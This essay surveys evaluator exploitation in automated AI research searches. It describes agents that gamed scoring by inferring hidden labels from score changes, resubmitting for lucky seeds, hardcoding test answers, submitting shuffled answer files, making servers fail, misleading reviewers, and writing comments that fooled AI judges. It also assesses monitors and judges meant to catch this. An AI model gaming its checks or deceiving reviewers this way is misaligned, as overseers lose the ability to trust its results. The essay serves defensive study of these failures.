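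Those programs are examples of *evaluator exploitation*, in which a candidate scores high because of a flaw in the scoring procedure rather than the intended quality. This differs from overfitting, which comes from judging candidates on a finite sample and can be reduced with a larger one. The packing task has no sample to overfit. In tasks that do use a sample, more data of the same kind cannot correct a score that is wrong by construction, because they only make the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise.

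Automated searches exploited their evaluators before language models existed. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) describes a genetic algorithm that had to produce a program for sorting lists. Its program returned an empty list, which passed because the checker tested only whether the output was in order. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects such anecdotes and reports similar exploits under different optimisation methods, so the problem is not specific to one search algorithm.

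Most of the evidence consists of case reports. A careful report can show that an exploit is possible and how it worked, but it can't establish how often searches are affected, because researchers write up the striking failures, can't report failures they didn't notice, and rarely count the searches in which nothing went wrong.

### Anthropic's weak-to-strong study

Wen and colleagues published the most detailed report in April 2026, about the search that produced the swap-consistency method. Training a strong model on a weak model's labels is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success was the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

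PGR = (student's performance − weak teacher's performance) / (performance with true labels − weak teacher's performance)

If the teacher is 60 percent accurate, training on true labels would give 80 percent, and a new method gives 75 percent, the PGR is 0.75.

The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The three tasks were to predict which of two chat answers people prefer, whether a solution to a math problem is correct, and whether a program is correct. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the chat task in separate sandboxes and shared their findings and code. The researchers had removed all the true labels from the sandboxes. An external program scored the submissions, as in AIRA2, and the agents could submit as many times as they wanted.

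The best method reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days, 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. Two of the researchers had earlier spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions turned their test set into a validation set. The 0.97 is the highest score from a long adaptive search, so it would probably be somewhat too high even if no agent had exploited anything.

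But the agents did exploit the evaluation, in ways that none of the researchers had predicted.

| What agents did | Would more test data of the same kind help? |
|---|---|
| Picked the most common answer to each mathematics problem, which was often correct | No, the pattern recurs in new data |
| Grouped programs by the language model that wrote them, since some models were right more often | No, the pattern recurs in new data |
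| Ran the programs to see which ones worked | No, this works on any program |
| Tried many random seeds and built on the luckiest result | Yes, luck matters less on a larger test set |
| Inferred hidden labels from changes in the returned score | Only partly, because each label would count for less |

Running the programs gives correct labels, but a method that relies on it has learned nothing from the weak teacher. The shortcuts in the first two rows also scored well on a second test set that the researchers had prepared for each task. These sets differed from the training data, for example by using problems from another mathematics competition. The researchers therefore used the chat task for the search and kept mathematics and code for later tests.

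Agents recovered labels for the five test examples about which their predictions were least certain. On a test set of 1,000 examples, five labels could change accuracy by at most half a point, but an agent could repeat the process. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of search. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and the same exploits appeared. Less detailed scores might work better. The Ladder's rule of reporting only clear improvements would hide the effect of a single label, and one-bit feedback would reveal less per submission, but Wen and colleagues tested neither.

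Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, adds that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used exploits. Neither account reports how many there were or estimates how many went undetected.

### Transfer to new tasks and to production

To check whether the gains were real, the researchers applied two of the best methods from the chat task to mathematics and code. They could adjust the hyperparameters but not the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter twice the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before any training, which were much weaker for code.

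The transfer is good evidence that the best method did more than exploit the chat evaluation, because labels recovered from chat data are useless on mathematics problems. The exact figures are less certain because adjusting hyperparameters for each new task may have introduced some selection bias.

A trial with Anthropic's production training system was less successful. The researchers used a method that estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, combines this estimate with the strong model's own assessment, and trains on the corrected labels. On Claude Sonnet 4, the best configuration improved the held-out result by 0.5 points, within the noise. Wen and colleagues attribute this to how they elicited the model's assessments, which produced signals too weak to correct many labels.

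Anthropic calls the method in this trial the agents' "most effective", but the technical report identifies it as one that had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. The researchers did not report a production trial of the method that scored 0.97, so that method has not been shown to fail in production.

### The follow-up on ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a search with many more safeguards. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, and each method could train the model for about 30 minutes on one processor.

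Each problem had three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The search maximised the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises methods that neglect any one benchmark. A method with shares of 80, 80 and 10 percent has an ordinary mean of 57 percent but a geometric mean of 40 percent. A separate check rejected methods that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

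The agents submitted trained models and never saw the test examples. Submitting a model instead of a list of predictions also makes it much harder to recover labels, because an agent can't easily change one answer without changing others. Before any training, a language model read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers.

The best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the problem. Chen and colleagues note that each figure is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores and therefore too high. The held-out tests therefore matter more. On all ten problems, the method with the highest search score also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers then used this benchmark to choose among the leading methods, which made it a selection set. They judged the chosen methods with Petri, an automated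 audit that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every problem and conversation length. They also improved larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original.

After the runs, another monitor read the agents' full records, including their reasoning. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer (some cases fell into more than one group). Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked. The researchers excluded all 39.

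The 2.4 percent includes only the cases that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases of cheating, because this model's misbehaviour still tends to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for future models. The figure also can't show whether the new safeguards reduced cheating, since the April study reported no rate for comparison.

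In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for data to train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The winning data closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The experiment used Petri to score both the search and the final result, so the 65 percent is subject to selection bias and to any flaws in Petri that the search exploited.

### AlphaEvolve in mathematics

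AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to improve a program over many generations. The user supplies a problem description, a starting program and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve cannot modify. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who used it for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments.

Protecting the evaluation function did not prevent exploits, because the function still relies on some of what a candidate returns. One user described a program that had redefined what the length of a list meant. Another said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Users spent much of their effort closing such loopholes. Before committing to a run of several days, they typically ran a short experiment, looked at the resulting constructions or pictures of them, corrected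 the evaluation function and started again.

Bäuerle and colleagues call exploits a frequent failure but do not count them, so we can't determine from their study what share of the 2,300 experiments was affected. Their users could also spot exploits more easily than many people who run searches, because a mathematician can see that a proposed arrangement of points breaks the rules, while a list of predicted labels offers no such clue.

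### The Gemini probe search

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used AlphaEvolve to design probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, in this case to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The search started from a standard design and scored about 2,500 alternatives by their weighted error on validation data. It reduced test error from 3.53 percent to 2.53 percent, which closed about half of the gap between the starting design and the best possible probe.

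That improvement is real but smaller than the validation scores suggested. Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early gain came partly from lucky random seeds, and they reduced this noise by training each candidate with several seeds. The shortfall may also have arisen because the test data deliberately differed from the validation data and included very long prompts, or because the search weighted the types of error differently from the final test. The study does not separate these causes.

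Choosing among seeds can be legitimate, because some seeds produce better probes and a validation set can help find them. For their final comparison, Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. This lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average, though the median reduction was 0.003. The problem in Anthropic's first study was that agents chose seeds by the same score that would be reported as the result.

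A second search by the same team did exploit its evaluator. It looked for prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and the scoring code counted a missing response as a success. Some candidates scored well by making the server fail. Counting missing responses as failures reduced the problem. Kramár and colleagues found such surprises common and recommend starting with a small search and tracking measures that the search does not optimise.

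### Critique before the run

Checking the evaluator before a search can prevent a wasted run. AlphaEvolve's interface includes a critique agent, a language model that compares each new experiment with a list of known loopholes. Users found it helpful, but exploits remained common in later experiments. Bäuerle and colleagues say that the evidence for such tools is limited, and they do not report how many flaws the agent found or missed.

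Other teams have found and repaired flaws without measuring how many remained. *AgentDiscover* (2026) reports that several evaluators from earlier work could be exploited, and corrects them. In a search for cosmology algorithms, *MadEvolve* (2026) found that poorly constructed metrics led to exploits and that changing the metric effectively eliminated them. These cases show that a known flaw is often easy to fix, but they give little reason to think that no unknown flaws remain. In Anthropic's first study, new exploits followed each round of repairs.

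A language model can also check each candidate's code for exploits before it runs. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a model trained to write machine-learning programs. On difficult tasks, early versions learned to submit a shuffled copy of the example answer file, which earned a small reward without attempting the task. The developers had another model check each program before running it and gave detected exploits a reward of −0.5. They report no error rates for this check.

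### An independent check of each candidate

In Vesper, the system behind the circle-packing experiment, a separate agent reads each candidate program after scoring and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring code. Programs flagged as exploits cannot become parents of later ones.

The checker flagged 7.8 percent of candidates from GPT-5.2-Codex, the stronger of two OpenAI models, in one setting and 16.6 percent in another, where agents could also consult a database of past attempts. It flagged none from the weaker model, GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. The result is suggestive, but it rests on two models, one task and two runs per setting. Nobody measured how many sound programs the checker rejected or how many exploits it missed. It is plausible that the weaker model produced no exploits, because its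 highest scores came from possible packings even when the checker was off.

The benefit to the search is less clear. Ishibashi and colleagues write that the checker improved the stronger model's results, but their results table does not support this. Without the database, the best valid score was 2.63599 both with and without the checker. With the database, the best valid score was lower with the checker (2.63110) than without it (2.63599). Checking also used tokens, so the search produced about a quarter fewer candidates on the same budget.

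In the runs without the checker, the researchers removed exploits afterwards by discarding every score above 3. Such a filter is easy to apply where possible scores have a limit, but it misses exploits that raise the score by a plausible amount. For example, an invalid packing that scored 2.7 would have passed as a new record.

### Held-out tests and judges

EvilGenie is one of the few studies that compare ways to detect such exploits. Gabor and colleagues gave coding agents 154 difficult programming problems, along with test cases that the agents could read and edit. For each problem, the researchers held back 30 percent of the tests, up to a maximum of ten. People then reviewed the solutions that at least one automatic method had flagged.

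On the 145 problems with sound tests, the agents rarely wrote the expected answers into their programs. OpenAI's Codex did so on 0.7 percent of problems, Claude Code on 2.1 percent and Gemini CLI on none. On nine problems whose tests were wrong or rejected valid answers, the rates were 44, 33 and 22 percent, respectively. Gabor and colleagues built the environment to make cheating easy, so these rates cannot be applied to ordinary searches. But the difference suggests that a faulty test can provoke exploits, since an honest solution may be unable to pass.

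The hidden tests flagged some honest attempts and missed some partial solutions. Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Ten of these were exploits or partial solutions that handled only some inputs, and the other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed a rare case. Three partial solutions by Claude Code passed every test because both the visible and hidden tests lacked the inputs they could not handle. More tests from the same collection might not have helped.

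A language model that read the code did better. Used as a judge, GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 1 percent of legitimate solutions and missed 16.7 percent of the exploits. Gabor and colleagues cite a comparable evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which the rates were 4.6 and 16.7 percent. EvilGenie's miss rate is based on 12 exploits, two of which GPT-5 missed, so the true rate could be from about 2 to 48 percent. Both misses involved a problem that had an incorrect test. The reviewers did not read every unflagged solution, so GPT-5 may have missed other exploits.

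A judge with these error rates would help a short search more than a long one. Suppose 1 percent of candidates contain an exploit that gives a top score. Without a judge, a search over 100 candidates would choose an exploit 63 percent of the time. A judge that misses one exploit in six would lower this to about 15 percent. With the same judge, a search over 1,000 candidates would choose an exploit 81 percent of the time, because a single missed exploit is enough to get the top score.

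This calculation assumes that the misses are independent, but a search may come to favor programs with flaws the judge overlooks. *AI Finds A Way* describes a system called ACES, in which a language model wrote misleading comments into its code and the AI judge scored the comments instead of the program. A judge becomes part of the fitness function when its verdicts affect the search, so it is safer to check the final candidate with a different judge whose verdicts were never used in the search.

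### Audits across subgroups

A correctly computed score can also reward the wrong candidate. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) had an agent improve a model that predicts how much land burns in each region of the world. The old model predicted too much fire in several regions that seldom burn. Lowering its predictions everywhere would correct those regions but worsen the forecast for boreal forests, which do burn.

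| Candidate | Global score | Average change in boreal regions |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger correction | 0.6774 | −0.086 |
| Gentler correction | 0.6767 | −0.004 |

A search that ranks by global score would choose the stronger correction, even though the scores differ by only 0.0007, which is within the noise. An external monitor that used a language model to review the regional results rejected the stronger correction and accepted the gentler one.

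Srinivasan and Paragiri present this as one clean instance and leave open how often such an audit changes the outcome. They also don't report a false alarm rate, which could be high if there are many subgroups. If an audit tests 20 regions separately at the 5 percent level, a harmless change will on average appear to damage one of them. Naming the important regions in advance and checking any apparent damage on fresh data would reduce false alarms. An audit also can't find harm in a subgroup it doesn't measure.

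### New datasets

Wen and colleagues recommend testing an agent's methods on entirely new datasets. One advantage over code review is that nobody has to recognise the exploit. A method that depends on a quirk of one dataset should fail on datasets without that quirk, even if the code looks reasonable.

The new data must not share the quirk that the shortcut exploits. The mathematics shortcut worked on problems from another competition because the most common answer tended to be correct there too. Test sets that different people built for different purposes are less likely to share a quirk. This may explain why the methods in the August study generalised when the agents optimised several benchmarks at once, but not when they optimised only one.

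A method can also fail on a new dataset without having exploited its evaluator. The second-best method from the April study did badly on code, seemingly because it relied on an ability that the student model lacked rather than on an exploit. No study has measured how often tests on new datasets expose exploits or how often sound methods fail them. Inspecting a failed method can help show whether it used an exploit.
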